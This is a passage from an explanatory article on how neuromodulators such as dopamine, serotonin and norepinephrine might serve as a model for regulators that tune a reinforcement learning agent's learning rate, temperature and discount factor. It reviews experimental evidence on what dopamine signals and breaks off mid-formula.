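# Neuromodulation as a model for regulating AI agents above the policy level

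## What is neuromodulation, and what is a regulator above the policy?

Neuromodulation is signalling in the nervous system in which a small group of neurons releases a chemical over a wide area, changing the way many other neurons respond and learn. The best-known neuromodulators are dopamine, serotonin, acetylcholine and norepinephrine (also called noradrenaline). Cortisol, which the adrenal glands release into the blood under stress, is strictly a hormone, but it is relevant here because it also reaches much of the brain at once.

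Since the late 1990s, researchers have compared neuromodulators with the settings of AI agents that learn by trial and error. These settings are a few numbers that control how fast the agent learns, how often it tries something new and how far ahead it looks. Engineers usually choose them by hand. If neuromodulators adjust the equivalent quantities automatically in animal brains, they offer a design for a regulator, which is a process outside the part of the agent that picks actions and which changes the agent's settings while it runs. How much of the design carries over depends on whether the agent is still learning and on what the chemicals do, which is disputed for most of them.

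### Few cells, wide release

Most communication between neurons runs through synapses, narrow contacts at which one cell signals to one other. *Mechanisms of neuromodulatory volume transmission* (Özçete, Banerjee and Kaeser, 2024) explains that synapses are precise because the sending cell releases its transmitter tens of nanometres from the receptors that detect it, the gap between the cells keeps the transmitter from drifting away, and the signal arrives within about a millisecond.

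Neuromodulators mostly travel by another route, called volume transmission. Small swellings along the axons release the chemical into the fluid between cells, where it spreads, thins out and acts on any nearby receptor. Özçete and colleagues cite a recent study which found that only about 1% of the swellings on dopamine axons face a synaptic partner. For serotonin in one part of the cortex, the average distance from swelling to receptor is about 8 micrometres, more than a hundred times the distance at a synapse.

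Very few cells release neuromodulators. Avery and Krichmar (2017), in *Neuromodulatory Systems and Their Interactions*, put the source populations at thousands of neurons in a rodent and tens of thousands in a human. The locus coeruleus, the brainstem nucleus that supplies most of the brain's norepinephrine, has about 50,000 cells in humans, according to *Progressive noradrenergic degeneration and motor cortical dysfunction in Parkinson’s disease*, and they reach the cortex, thalamus, amygdala, hippocampus and cerebellum.

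The effects of neuromodulators are also usually slower. Most of their receptors start a chain of chemical reactions inside the cell rather than opening a channel in its membrane. The effects can last for seconds, minutes or longer, according to *Impact of distinct neurotransmitter release modes on neuronal signaling*.

A neuromodulator's effect depends on the receptor it binds to. In the striatum, a deep brain structure involved in choosing actions, dopamine excites cells with D1-family receptors and inhibits cells with D2-family receptors. Serotonin has 14 receptor subtypes and norepinephrine has nine, so it makes little sense to ask what serotonin does without specifying where. An engineer who copies this arrangement can easily broadcast a single number, but must still decide how each part of the system should respond to it.

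The source neurons also have two ways of firing. In tonic firing they fire steadily, at 0.2 to 10 spikes a second for dopamine cells. In phasic firing they produce short bursts, typically 3 to 10 spikes at a rate above 10 a second. Theorists often treat the burst as an event and the tonic level as a slowly changing background. Probes that average over a large volume and a long time measure a stable background of about 2 nanomolar dopamine, but Özçete and colleagues argue that even at rest the real signal consists of brief, concentrated local releases.

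"Broadcast" is an idealisation in other ways too. The locus coeruleus has a fine internal map of which cells project where, according to *Research progress on the role of the locus coeruleus in cognitive function*. Acetylcholine fits the broadcast description least well. In *Quantitative anatomy and biophysical modeling of ascending neuromodulatory systems*, Colangelo, Muñoz and colleagues (2026) cite estimates that between 14% and 66% of the acetylcholine-releasing swellings in rodent cortex form synapses. Their simulation of rat cortex matched recordings better with synaptic release, or weak volume release, than with a strong diffuse signal. The computational theories below mostly leave out these details and treat each chemical as one number that the whole brain receives.

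### Reinforcement learning, with numbers

Those theories take their vocabulary from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. At each step the agent observes a state *s*, takes an action *a* and receives a reward *r*. Its policy, π(*a* | *s*), gives the probability of each action in each state. The aim is to find the policy that collects the most reward over time.

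"Over time" needs a definition, and the value function supplies it. The value of a state is the reward the agent can expect from there on, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

V(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here E stands for the average over everything that might happen. An agent does not know its values in advance, so it starts from guesses and corrects them. After each step it computes a reward prediction error, δ, which compares what it got, plus the discounted value of the state *s′* it has reached, with what it had expected:

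δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

It then moves the old estimate by a fraction α of that error. The fraction is the learning rate:

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

Suppose an agent values a lever at 0.5, pulls it and receives a reward of 1, and the episode ends. With no next state to count, the prediction error is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A slow learner with a learning rate of 0.1 raises its estimate to 0.55, and a fast learner with a rate of 0.5 raises it to 0.75. If the lever keeps giving a reward of 1, the fast learner's estimate passes 0.95 after four pulls and the slow learner's after 22. But the fast learner also reacts more strongly to a single missed reward. If the second pull gives nothing, its estimate drops from 0.75 to 0.375, while the slow learner's drops only from 0.55 to 0.495. *Chapter 9. Meta-Learning*, a textbook chapter from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST), gives the rule of thumb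 that the learning rate α should be about 1/N to average over roughly the last N outcomes. In a world that never changes, it is best to let the rate fall as 1/t, where t is the number of experiences so far, so that every outcome has equal weight.

Values alone do not settle what to do. An agent that always takes the option with the highest estimate never finds out whether its other estimates are wrong. The usual remedy is to choose at random with a bias towards the better options, and the most common rule of this kind is the softmax:

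P(a) = exp(Q(a)/τ) / Σ exp(Q(b)/τ)

Q(*a*) is the estimated value of action *a*, the sum runs over all available actions *b*, and τ is the temperature. If two actions are worth 1.0 and 0.5, the agent picks the better one about 99% of the time at a temperature of 0.1, about 73% at 0.5, and about 56% at 2. Many papers use the inverse temperature β = 1/τ instead, so a higher β means less randomness.

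The discount factor, γ, sets how much a distant reward counts. A reward of 10 that is twenty steps away is worth about 1.2 now if γ is 0.9, and about 8.2 if γ is 0.99. Given a choice between that reward and 2 now, an agent with a γ of 0.9 takes the 2, while an agent with a γ of 0.99 waits. But a γ close to 1 also makes values very large, as OIST explains. An agent that earns 1 at every step has a value of 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. The prediction error then consists mostly of differences between large estimates, the reward just received has little effect on it, and learning takes a long time. If the goal is about n steps away, a sensible choice for γ is 1 − 1/n, which is 0.95 for twenty steps.

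### Doya's proposal

None of these numbers has a value that suits every task. The Japanese neuroscientist Kenji Doya based a theory of the brain on this problem. In *Metalearning, Neuromodulation and Emotion*, Doya (1999) observed that human experts had to tune learning robots by trial and error, which was why most of the robots worked only in laboratories, whereas even very simple animals adapt to unfamiliar surroundings on their own. The brain must therefore have some way to tune its own learning, and the widely projecting neuromodulators were a natural candidate. Doya matched each of four neuromodulators to a term in the equations above, and in 2002 developed the idea in *Metalearning and Neuromodulation*, which became the standard reference.

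| Neuromodulator | Quantity in the 2002 proposal | What an increase does |
|---|---|---|
| Dopamine | reward prediction error, δ | raises the estimate of what came before |
| Serotonin | discount factor, γ | makes delayed rewards count for more |
| Norepinephrine | inverse temperature, β | makes choice less random |
| Acetylcholine | learning rate, α | lets new outcomes replace old estimates faster |

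On this account, dopamine differs from the other three chemicals because it represents the prediction error, which the agent computes anew at every step. The other three represent settings that could in principle stay fixed for a lifetime. These settings govern how the brain learns from the prediction error and acts on what it has learned.

The proposal is attractive because there are good reasons to vary each setting, and they concern things an animal could plausibly sense. *Modulators of decision making* (Doya, 2008) gives many of these reasons. An animal in a familiar, reliable environment has no need to explore or learn, but it should do more of both if it suspects the world has changed. When events are largely random, looking far ahead only makes prediction harder, so the horizon should be shorter. A deadline also shortens the horizon, because an animal that must eat before sunset gains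 nothing from a later meal.

The scheme leaves out cortisol and has no setting for risk. Its value function averages over outcomes, so it assigns the same value to a sure reward of 1 and an even chance of 0 or 2. Doya's 2008 review does discuss risk, using the example of insurance, where people accept an average loss to improve the worst case. The review models this by bending either the curve that turns amounts of reward into value or the one that turns probabilities into weights. Its table of the chemical and anatomical systems behind decisions still has no entry for cortisol.

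Later work has also departed from the assignment of one chemical to one setting. Avery and Krichmar point to later models in which serotonin or norepinephrine controls the learning rate. Doya's view of serotonin has changed too. In *Serotonergic modulation of cognitive computations*, Doya, Miyazaki and Miyazaki (2021) conjecture that it signals how much time and how many resources are available. Such a signal would summarize the animal's circumstances and affect the learning rate, exploration, discounting and risk all at once. The four-way table is best read as a set of hypotheses with a shared notation, and the evidence for them is very uneven.

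### What counts as a regulator

The same idea can be defined exactly for an artificial agent. Its policy is π(*a* | *s*; *w*, *z*), where *w* stands for the trained weights and *z* for the settings. A regulator is a second function, *z* = g(*m*), that maps measurements *m* to settings. It is "above" the policy in the sense that it affects actions only through the settings. If the regulator stops, the agent keeps using its last settings.

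Under this definition, a monitor that lowers the temperature after a run of bad surprises is a regulator. A filter that blocks a dangerous command is not, because it acts on individual actions rather than on a setting. Annealing, a fixed schedule that lowers the temperature as training proceeds, does not quite qualify because it changes a setting but depends only on elapsed training time.

The brain fits the definition loosely. The serotonin cells receive strong connections from the prefrontal cortex, so the circuits being regulated also help drive the regulator. Neuromodulators might also be the means by which a decision made elsewhere reaches the rest of the brain, rather than the controller itself. *Meta-learning in natural and artificial intelligence* (Wang, 2020) reviews evidence that activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the front of the brain, tracks how changeable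 the environment has been and drives changes in the learning rate. Other work cited there describes this region and parts of the prefrontal cortex as a "meta-controller" that selects which of two learning systems to rely on.

What a regulator can achieve depends on which settings still have an effect, and that differs sharply between kinds of agent.

A regulator has the most to adjust in an agent that is still learning. It can change the learning rate, temperature and discount factor, and each change has lasting effects because it shapes the estimates the agent will use later. If the regulator raises the learning rate for an hour, the resulting changes to the weights remain after the rate comes back down, including any mistakes the agent learned in that hour.

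In a frozen policy, one whose weights no longer change, the learning rate has no effect because there are no updates for it to scale. In the lever example, the estimate stays at 0.5 whatever α is. Changing the discount factor mostly has no effect either, because training has already built it into the values. It matters at runtime only if the agent plans ahead as it acts, or if its designers trained it to accept γ as an input. Temperature still works because it applies when the agent chooses an action. Risk level can also work if the agent has learned the spread of possible rewards as well as their average, which OIST notes permits cautious or risk-seeking selection. A regulator may also still have something to measure. In their survey *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots*, Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2017) point out that emotion-like signals derive from quantities like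 the agent's values and may well persist after learning has finished.

An agent's behaviour can still change after its weights are frozen, however. OIST describes a 2018 experiment in which researchers trained a recurrent network, one that carries an internal state from step to step, on many versions of a two-option gambling task. After they fixed its weights, the network still adapted to new payout odds because its internal state kept track of them. This adaptation happens inside the policy, without a regulator. Anyone who adds a regulator to such an agent has to account for this existing adaptation.

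A language model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text, and an agent built on one acts by writing, for instance by issuing commands to a computer. The model's weights are normally fixed at runtime, but its behaviour depends heavily on the text it is given, which researchers call in-context learning. Many such agents have no explicit value estimate from which to compute a prediction error. They do have a temperature, but it governs the choice of the next word fragment, and a plan may run to thousands of fragments. Raising the temperature may spoil the wording before it makes the plan more adventurous. A regulator may therefore do better to adjust other settings, such as the instructions in the prompt or the model's internal activations.

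### Four questions for transfer

It is easy to name a variable "dopamine" and claim an inspiration from biology. A stricter standard comes from Lee, Liebana and colleagues (2024), in *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation*, who break the step from brain to agent into four parts. They amount to four questions:

1. What does the signal change in the animal's learning or behaviour, and which setting of an agent corresponds to it?
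2. What does the signal report?
3. What can an artificial agent measure in its place?
4. What function turns that measurement into a value for the setting?

Their worked example is norepinephrine. For the first question they follow Doya: it changes the balance between exploring and exploiting, so the setting is the temperature. For the second they turn to a theory by Angela Yu and Peter Dayan, in which norepinephrine reports unexpected uncertainty, the surprise that goes beyond the known unreliability of outcomes and suggests that the rules have changed. As a stand-in they use disagreement within an ensemble. Several copies of the learner estimate the same value, and the variance among their estimates, which they write ℰ, shows how much the agent has yet to learn. The spread of the outcomes themselves, 𝒜, stands in for expected uncertainty. Two formulas answer the fourth question:

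α = ℰ / (ℰ + 𝒜)  and  β = 1 / (average of ℰ over actions)

If ℰ is 0.1 and 𝒜 is 0.9, the learning rate is 0.1, because most of the surprise is noise that the agent should ignore. If the two are equal, the learning rate rises to 0.5. The temperature equals the average disagreement, so in the earlier example an average of 0.1 gives the better option 99% of the choices and an average of 2 gives it 56%. Lee and colleagues built an agent from these formulas and tested it on a gambling task with changing odds.

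Taking the questions one at a time shows where a design is weak. On the first question, Doya argued from phasic norepinephrine, which goes with focused, less random behaviour, whereas Lee and colleagues use the tonic level, which goes with distraction and exploration. Norepinephrine therefore raises β in Doya's account and lowers it in Lee's, so a designer who writes only "norepinephrine controls temperature" has not specified the direction. On the third question, the match is loose because an ensemble also disagrees at the very start of learning, when no rule has changed. The formula for β is also sensitive to the scale of the rewards. It uses a variance, which grows with the square of the rewards, so if every reward becomes ten times larger, the gap between two options grows tenfold and the temperature a hundredfold. An agent that picked the better option 99% of the time now picks it 62%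 of the time, although only the units have changed. The formula for α is a ratio, so it does not have this problem.

Lee and colleagues conclude that the evidence does not settle what serotonin signals, and they leave it out of their agent.

The test is meant for agents that keep learning, so it assumes that the setting has an effect. For a frozen policy or a language model, that needs checking first, since a design could answer all four questions well and still adjust a learning rate when there are no updates for it to scale. Whether the biology is right is also a separate question from whether the engineering works. A regulator that raises exploration when an ensemble's predictions disagree may be useful even if norepinephrine turns out to do something else, and a correct account of norepinephrine may describe a signal that has no counterpart in an artificial agent.

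## What does dopamine control?

In Doya's scheme, dopamine carries the prediction error and is not one of the settings. If this is right, dopamine is a teaching signal and not a good model for a regulator. Other accounts make dopamine a regulator, proposing that it sets the learning rate, the speed of action, the amount of exploration, or the amount of evidence an animal needs before it acts. The prediction-error account is still the standard one, but recent experiments have exposed gaps in it, and part of the evidence for it fits a rival account just as well.

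### The prediction error in dopamine cells

*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) used the equations of reinforcement learning to explain recordings from single dopamine cells in monkeys. In one task, a monkey had to touch a lever after a light came on, and then received a drop of fruit juice. At first, most dopamine cells fired a short burst when the juice arrived. After several days of training, the monkey reached for the lever as soon as it saw the light, and the cells fired at the light instead of the juice. If the monkey then made a mistake and got no juice, the cells' firing fell well below its resting rate at the moment when the juice would normally have come. This was more than a second after the light, with no other cue to mark the time.

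Cells that signalled only reward would have kept responding to the juice. The prediction error, δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s), reproduces all three results. Suppose a reward of 1 always follows a cue, γ is 1 and the learning rate is 0.5. The cue comes at unpredictable times, so the state before it keeps a value of 0, and the error at the cue equals the cue's current value.

| Trial | Value of the cue | Error at the cue | Error at the time of reward |
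|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Third | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| After many trials | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward fails to arrive | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The account also explains blocking, a finding from older learning experiments. If a rat has learned that a light predicts food, and the experimenter then adds a sound to the light, the rat learns nothing about the sound because the light already predicts the food and there is no error to learn from. The dopamine response also depends on timing. When experimenters delivered an expected drop of juice half a second early or late, dopamine neurons again fired a burst when the juice arrived, but their firing dipped at the usual time only if the juice was late.

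To predict a reward at a particular moment, the model needs to represent time. Schultz and colleagues assumed that a cue sets off a chain of internal signals, one for each moment after it, and that each signal has its own adjustable weight. They acknowledged that almost nothing was known about how the brain represents time. Because of the assumed chain, the model's prediction forms first near the reward and then gradually moves back to the cue.

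They also saw that a single broadcast number has limits. Dopamine cells responded in the same way to juice and to a morsel of apple, so the signal does not identify the reward. An agent that learns from this signal alone might learn to approach food when it is thirsty. Puffs of air and drops of salt water did not produce the bursts, which left open how the brain learns about punishment. Some theorists attribute that learning to serotonin. *Neuronal Reward and Decision Signals* (Schultz, 2015) describes dopamine as a global reward signal to the striatum and frontal cortex, and adds that other cells in the striatum, amygdala and frontal cortex send error signals to selected groups of neurons.

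The cells that receive dopamine can also respond differently to good and bad surprises, so one broadcast signal can drive two kinds of learning. In a common model, bursts act mainly on D1 receptors in a "go" pathway and make the action more likely in future, while dips act mainly on the more sensitive D2 receptors in a "no go" pathway and make it less likely.

### Different errors in different cells

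Schultz and colleagues described the responses of dopamine cells as relatively homogeneous, with each kind of response appearing in 55% to 80% of the cells. Later work found that the differences between cells may carry information. This theory, called distributional coding, came from a method that engineers had already developed for artificial agents. A distributional learner stores many estimates of reward, some optimistic and some pessimistic, which together describe the range of possible rewards, whereas an ordinary learner stores only the average.

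It needs only a small change to the learning rule. Each cell, or each unit in an artificial network, has one learning rate for positive errors, α⁺, and another for negative errors, α⁻. Suppose that a cue leads to a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability. The estimate stops moving when the average push upwards equals the average push downwards:

α⁺(1 − V) = α⁻V,  so  V = α⁺ / (α⁺ + α⁻)

A unit with equal rates settles at 0.5, the true average. If α⁺ is three times α⁻, the unit settles at 0.75, and if α⁻ is three times α⁺, it settles at 0.25. When the cue leads to a guaranteed reward of 0.5, all three units settle at 0.5. The spread between the units therefore reflects how uncertain the reward is, even when the average is the same. An agent could use the pessimistic estimates to act more cautiously.

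The theory predicts that a reward of 0.6 after the uncertain cue should excite the pessimistic cell, which expects less, and inhibit the optimistic cell, which expects more. *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning* (Dabney, Kurth-Nelson et al., 2020) tested this by reanalysing recordings from mice that had received one of seven reward sizes at random. Cells differed in the reward size at which their response switched from a dip to a burst. Those with high switching points also responded more steeply to positive errors than to negative ones, as the learning rule requires for optimistic cells.

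Three studies extended the idea in 2025. Lowet and colleagues found that cells in the mouse striatum represent the variance of reward as well as its average. Cells with D1 receptors mostly represented the high end of the distribution, and cells with D2 receptors the low end. Destroying the dopamine input disorganised the representation of the distribution, but the representation of the average remained. Masset and colleagues found that dopamine cells also differ in how steeply they discount delayed rewards, and that a cell's discount factor in one task correlated with its discount factor in another. Sousa and colleagues combined the two ideas in a map of the possible sizes and times of future rewards. If these results hold, the discount factor is spread over many dopamine cells, so it does not depend only on a separate chemical, which was Doya's proposal.

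Some dopamine cells seem to signal an error unrelated to reward. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) trained mice to go to a left or right port depending on whether a burst of tones was mostly low or mostly high. Dopamine in the ventral striatum followed reward, as expected under the standard account. Dopamine in the tail of the striatum, at the back, rose when the mouse turned towards the side opposite the recording site, and unexpectedly large or small rewards had no significant effect on it.

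They interpret the signal in the tail as an action prediction error, the difference between the action an animal takes and how strongly the situation predicted that action. If a mouse goes left 60% of the time when it hears a certain sound, the error when it goes left is 0.4, whether or not a reward follows. Learning from this error strengthens whatever the animal usually does. The signal in the tail shrank as the mice learned the task, and changes in speed and turning did not account for the decline. It was smaller when a mouse repeated its last response to the same sound, and it grew when the mouse made the same movement in response to white noise instead of the familiar tones.

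The signal also affects learning. Mice that had lost the dopamine cells projecting to the tail learned more slowly and reached a lower level of performance. When Greenstreet and colleagues stimulated dopamine release there as mice responded to a sound, the mice became more likely to repeat that response. Stimulation at the time of the outcome or in the ventral striatum had no such effect. In their simulations, an agent with only action prediction errors could not learn to seek reward, because it could not tell good habits from bad ones. When the agent also had reward prediction errors, the action prediction errors stabilised responses that reward had already made common. But the interpretation leaves much of the signal unexplained. A model based on the events of the task explained a median of only 5.5% of the variance in the tail signal, compared with 31.3% in the ventral striatum.

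### A larger error or a faster learner?

The accounts above disagree about which error dopamine carries. Another group of researchers doubts that it carries an error at all and proposes that it sets the learning rate. The two ideas are hard to separate because the learning rate and the error appear only as a product in the basic update, V ← V + αδ. If a drug multiplies every prediction error by a constant k, the change in value becomes αkδ, the same as if the learning rate were kα. In the lever example, an agent with a learning rate of 0.5 and errors shrunk to a fifth of their normal size raises its estimate from 0.5 to 0.55, as does an agent with a learning rate of 0.1 and normal errors.

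In *Simulated synapse loss induces depression-like behaviors in deep reinforcement learning* (2024), Chalmers, Duarte and colleagues built artificial agents to compare theories of depression. They simulated weak dopamine signalling by multiplying the prediction error by 0.1, which they noted is "mathematically identical" to lowering the learning rate. Measuring only how fast an animal or a patient learns therefore cannot show whether a drug has changed the size of the prediction error or the learning rate.

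Applying a gain to the error is not always equivalent to changing the learning rate. Many neural networks use weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each update. The learning rate usually scales both the learning and the decay, whereas a gain on the error scales only the learning. Some common training methods, such as Adam, divide each update by the recent size of the gradients, so a constant gain on the error has almost no effect, while the learning rate keeps its full effect. If the gain differs for positive and negative errors, it produces the optimistic or pessimistic learner of distributional coding, which no single learning rate can reproduce.

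Experimenters can also distinguish between the two ideas in an animal by adding dopamine when the error is negative. Suppose the error is −0.2 and the learning rate is 0.1, so the estimate falls by 0.02. If dopamine is the error and stimulation adds 0.5 to it, the error becomes 0.3 and the estimate rises by 0.03. If dopamine is the learning rate and stimulation doubles it, the estimate falls by 0.04 instead.

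*Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action* (Coddington, Lindo and Dudman, 2023) reports an experiment of this kind. Mesolimbic dopamine is dopamine that midbrain cells send to the ventral striatum. Thirsty mice heard a tone and received sweetened water a second after it ended. The water came whatever they did, but over about 800 trials they learned to collect it sooner, partly by licking in advance. The paper describes this as policy learning, in which the animal adjusts its behaviour directly instead of first learning what each state is worth. In the paper's model, dopamine sets how much the mouse learns from its performance error, which is the difference between how quickly it collected the water and how quickly it expected to.

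Errors tend to be negative when a mouse is already licking as the water arrives, because most changes from near-best performance are for the worse, and positive when it has not started to lick, because it can mostly only improve. Coddington and colleagues stimulated dopamine cells as the water arrived, in one group only on trials with advance licking and in another only on trials without it. The stimulation was brief and roughly doubled the natural response to reward. The mice stimulated on trials with advance licking ended up licking less in advance than the other group, although the stimulation should have encouraged their licking if dopamine were a reward or a positive error. Their dopamine response to the tone was also much smaller, at 0.3 standardised units compared with 2.6. Of the five models the researchers compared, only the one in which dopamine sets the learning rate predicted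 the results for both groups.

Nine mice that did not receive this stimulation provide further evidence. Those with larger dopamine responses to reward in the first 100 trials tended to be slower to collect it at the end of training, with a correlation of 0.81. If the size of the response were the size of the error driving learning, mice with larger responses would be expected to collect the reward faster.

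The effect of stimulation depended heavily on its strength. In another group of mice, longer and stronger stimulation on licking trials increased licking, as an error signal would. The researchers also paired a flash of light with stimulation for about 750 trials. The mice developed a dopamine response to the flash when the stimulation was about five times larger than a natural reward response, but not when it was the same size. Coddington and colleagues point out that such large stimulation is common in the field. Some of the causal evidence for the prediction-error account may therefore come from dopamine levels that rarely occur naturally. The study's decisive groups had only six and five mice, and its reasoning depends on performance errors that the researchers inferred from behaviour.

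### Why the time between rewards matters

A different challenge is that animals learn in fewer trials when rewards are farther apart. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) trained two groups of mice to expect sugar water after a short tone. One group had about a minute between trials and the other about ten minutes. The first group needed 94 trials on average before licking in response to the tone, and the second needed 8.8. Both groups therefore needed about an hour and a half of training, and the first group's extra trials didn't shorten it. The dopamine response to the tone followed the same pattern, appearing after 36 trials in the first group and 3.6 in the second.

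Mice needed 176 trials at 30-second intervals and 16.7 trials at 300-second intervals, which again comes to about an hour and a half in each case. Across the four groups, the amount learned from each reward was proportional to the time between rewards. The rule failed at one-hour intervals, where it predicted 1.3 trials and the mice needed 3.6. It held for mice that learned to expect a shock.

Burke and colleagues tested several other explanations. Giving mice only six trials a day at one-minute intervals did not speed up their learning, so the number of rewards per day was not the cause. Leaving them in the apparatus for another 55 minutes did not help either. Adding other tones between widely spaced trials did not slow learning. The clearest test withheld the reward on half the trials, which doubled the time between rewards but not between tones. These mice needed 45 rewards to learn, about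 half as many as mice that were rewarded on every trial.

Their explanation is that animals learn backwards from rewards. Whenever a reward arrives, the brain updates its estimate of how often the cue came before it, p(cue | reward). Bayes' rule turns this into the more useful forward prediction:

p(reward | cue) = p(cue | reward) × p(reward) / p(cue)

The brain updates the last fraction continuously, but the first term only when a reward arrives. For the result to make sense, both must cover the same stretch of the past. A learning rate of 1/N averages over about the last N outcomes, so to cover 100 minutes an animal needs a rate of 0.01 if rewards come every minute and 0.1 if they come every ten minutes. At one reward an hour, the rate would have to be 0.6. The rate cannot go above 1, which may partly explain why the rule breaks down at long intervals. In this model, dopamine controls whether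 the backward learning happens, so it acts more like a learning rate than an error.

The spacing results are stronger evidence against a fixed learning rate than against prediction errors. Burke and colleagues compared how well different models fitted the behaviour, using a score on which lower is better. A standard prediction-error model scored 445.5 and their own scored 347.2. A prediction-error model with a learning rate that grew with the time between rewards scored 352.7, almost as good as their own model's score. They object that the theory does not explain why the rate should grow this way. The adjusted model also still needed more training time when rewards were far apart, and it did not reproduce the final size of the dopamine response to the tone.

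The timing of the dips is a more direct problem for the standard account. In the table above, a cue with a value of 0.5 produces an error of −0.5 when the reward doesn't arrive, so the burst at the cue and the dip at a missing reward should develop together. If the prediction moves back from the reward one moment at a time, the dip should come first. But in six mice rewarded on half the trials, the response to the tone appeared after about 25 unrewarded trials and the dip only after about 107. Burke and colleagues acknowledge that a prediction-error model that learns the timing of the reward last might explain this. They also measured dopamine without manipulating it, so the experiment shows how learning and dopamine change together but not which causes the other.

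### Speed, exploration and the background level

Even if bursts and dips teach, the slowly changing background level of dopamine could do something else. The best-developed proposal comes from Niv, Daw and colleagues (2006), in *Tonic dopamine*, who wanted to explain why animals with little dopamine are slow and animals with a lot of it are energetic. Most models of reinforcement learning let the agent choose only what to do. In theirs, the agent also chooses how long to take over it, τ. Acting fast costs effort, which the model represents as C/τ. Acting slowly costs time that the agent could have spent earning other rewards. If the average reward per second is ρ, the lost time is worth ρτ. The total cost is lowest when

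τ = √(C/ρ)

With C equal to 1 and an average reward of 0.25 per second, the best time to take is 2 seconds. If the average reward rises to 1 per second, the best time falls to 1 second. The average reward is thus how much an animal loses for each second of delay, and Niv and colleagues propose that the background level of dopamine represents it. The model predicts that a richer environment speeds up everything an animal does. It also predicts that a hungry animal will work faster even for water, because it can then get back to looking for food sooner.

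The brain could compute the average reward by slowly averaging the bursts and dips, without a separate mechanism. *Safety out of control*, a review of dopamine's role in defence, points out that the average rate of prediction errors equals the average rate of rewards. The table of errors above shows why. In every row where the reward arrives, the two errors add up to 1, the size of the reward, however much the animal has learned. When the reward fails to arrive, they add up to 0.

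Evidence from people is mixed. *What Can Reinforcement Learning Models of Dopamine and Serotonin Tell Us* describes an experiment by Beierholm and colleagues in which volunteers responded faster when the average reward was higher. The link was stronger in those who had taken L-dopa, which the body turns into dopamine. *Computational Modeling of Parkinson's Disease Across Scales* reports that patients with Parkinson's disease, who lose dopamine cells, behave as if they underestimate the cost of time. But *Dopamine Manipulation Affects Response Vigor Independently of Opportunity Cost* (2016) tested the theory with two effort tasks in healthy volunteers and found that changing dopamine altered how vigorously they acted, independently of opportunity cost. There is good evidence that dopamine affects vigour, but it is not settled whether it does so by signalling the average reward.

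A second proposal is that the background level of dopamine controls exploration. *Thorndike's Law 2.0* (Beeler, 2012) reviews an experiment with mice that had permanently raised dopamine. The mice lived with two levers whose relative value kept changing. Their choices depended less on past rewards than those of normal mice did, which corresponds to a higher temperature in a reinforcement learning model. Beeler interprets high dopamine as a signal that an animal has energy to spare and so can explore, while low dopamine makes it conserve energy and keep to what has worked before.

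This finding is compatible with the many studies in which animals with more dopamine worked harder for rewards, because an animal can work harder and still be less selective. *Putting desire on a budget* explains that researchers have often inferred from those studies that dopamine ties behaviour more closely to reward, and this finding goes against that inference.

Beeler's result is harder to reconcile with an experiment in people by Eisenegger and colleagues, which Robbins and Cardinal (2019) report in *Computational psychopharmacology*. When choosing between possible gains, volunteers who took sulpiride, a drug that blocks D2 receptors, had a temperature 57% higher than those on placebo, and their learning rate did not change. In the earlier example of two actions worth 1.0 and 0.5 at a temperature of 0.5, an increase of that size would lower the share of better choices from 73% to 65%.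 So choices became more random both when dopamine was raised in mice and when one of its receptors was blocked in people. The drug's effect on behaviour in the whole sample was marginal, and became clear only when the researchers took blood levels and genetic differences into account.

The effects of dopamine drugs are hard to interpret, partly because they can reverse with dose. Dopamine cells have their own D2 receptors, which limit dopamine release. A low dose of a D2 blocker may mainly block these receptors and so increase dopamine, while a higher dose blocks the receptors on the cells that receive it. Eisenegger and colleagues used an unusually large dose of 800 milligrams to avoid this problem. Robbins and Cardinal note that in monkeys, low and high doses of a drug that stimulates D2 receptors made learning worse, while intermediate doses made it better. Testing a single dose of one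 drug may therefore reveal little about the direction of the effect.

### How much evidence before acting

The third proposal concerns the moment of decision. In the drift diffusion model, a decision-maker collects noisy evidence for two options until the balance reaches a threshold for one of them. The drift rate is the average speed at which evidence builds up. A lower threshold makes decisions faster, but noise determines more of them. With a drift rate of 1, noise of standard size and a distance of 2 between the thresholds, decisions take 0.76 seconds on average and 88% are correct. Reducing the distance to 1.8 lowers the average time to 0.64 seconds and accuracy to 86%.

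Chakroun, Wiehler and colleagues (2023), in *Dopamine regulates decision thresholds in human reinforcement learning in males*, gave 31 men L-dopa, haloperidol (a D2 blocker, at a low dose) and a placebo on separate occasions. The men learned to choose between options that paid off 80% and 20% of the time. A model that combined reinforcement learning with drift diffusion showed lower decision thresholds under both drugs than under placebo. The estimated change was −0.114 for L-dopa and −0.125 for haloperidol. The 95% interval excluded zero for haloperidol but just included it for L-dopa.

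The two drugs have the same effect, although one supplies dopamine and the other blocks its receptors. The researchers think the haloperidol dose was low enough to release the brake and raise dopamine. That is plausible, but they did not measure dopamine. The effect also appears only in the model. Median response times fell from 0.82 seconds on placebo to 0.79 on each drug, and accuracy fell from 87% to 84%, but neither difference was convincing by itself.

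The study by Chakroun and colleagues began as an attempt to repeat a well-known result, in which people on L-dopa earned more than people on haloperidol because they learned better from gains. It found little evidence of this, and the men earned almost exactly the same under both drugs. The original experiment had 13 people in each group and also included trials with losses, which the new one left out. The new study therefore doesn't refute the original result, but it does weaken one of the main pieces of human evidence that dopamine drugs change learning and not just performance.

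Threshold and temperature raise the same problem as error gain and learning rate. In the simplest drift diffusion model, the probability of choosing the better option is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−k·a·ΔQ))

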